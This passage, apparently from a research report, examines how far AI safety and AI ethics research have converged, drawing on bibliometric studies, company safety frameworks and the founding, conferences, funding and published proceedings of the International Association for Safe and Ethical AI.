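Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, so their respondents were probably more open to the other field than most researchers are. This makes the barriers they describe more significant, since even people who wanted to collaborate ran into them. If cost is a large part of the problem, funders could narrow the gap without settling any philosophical dispute. But Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", where researchers add a few participants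 to make weak evidence look sound.

### What the papers cannot show

Roytburg and Miller left out journals, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers only from two conferences. Neither study covers the STS journals in which scholars developed anticipatory governance, so both measure how far AI safety is from AI ethics, not from anticipatory governance. A safety researcher could borrow a scenario method from Guston without being counted as a bridge in either study.

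Silva's safety papers also correspond only loosely to frontier AI risk. Just 28 of the 2,182 mainly concern the control of AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Much of the work behind company thresholds appears in technical reports and on websites rather than at conferences.

Neither study traces citations between individual papers or looks at policy documents or decisions. Of the three degrees of joining, they offer evidence about shared words and some about shared methods, but none about whether both fields' findings changed a release. Company safety frameworks are one place to look for that evidence. Silva reports that most have no trigger for discrimination, with two exceptions. Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use, and Nvidia's requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale". A researcher could ask what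 that committee has reviewed and whether Nvidia changed anything as a result.

### A joint association

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most deliberate attempt to bring the two communities together. According to CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian organisation, a committee chaired by Stuart Russell began planning the association in May 2024, after the Bletchley summit, and it became a non-profit that November. It now has more than 2,000 members. Its council includes Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, both well known for work on AI ethics, and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is an affiliate.

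The association held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies, as Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports. The second, at UNESCO's Paris headquarters a year later, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. DFKI, a German AI research centre, helped run a workshop there on collaboration between disciplines.

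Some of the money comes from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, recommended a grant of $1.85 million for the association, and it recommended another $1.95 million in July 2026. These grants don't mean the institute sets the programme, but some researchers notice the imbalance. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said of the 2026 conference that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another thought the attempts at bridging had been superficial.

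Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study at that conference, pointed out that the association's call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe parallel tracks that never meet as a typical sign of compartmentalised coexistence. Roytburg and Miller want joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. They also suggest shared tests that would require a model both to resist attack and to treat groups fairly.

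The association published its conference papers in July 2026. A search of the Proceedings of IASEAI Conference returns 58 items, on subjects from privacy in language models to which chores people want robots to do. Counting how many have authors from both fields would be a simple way to find out whether meeting in one place has led people to work together.
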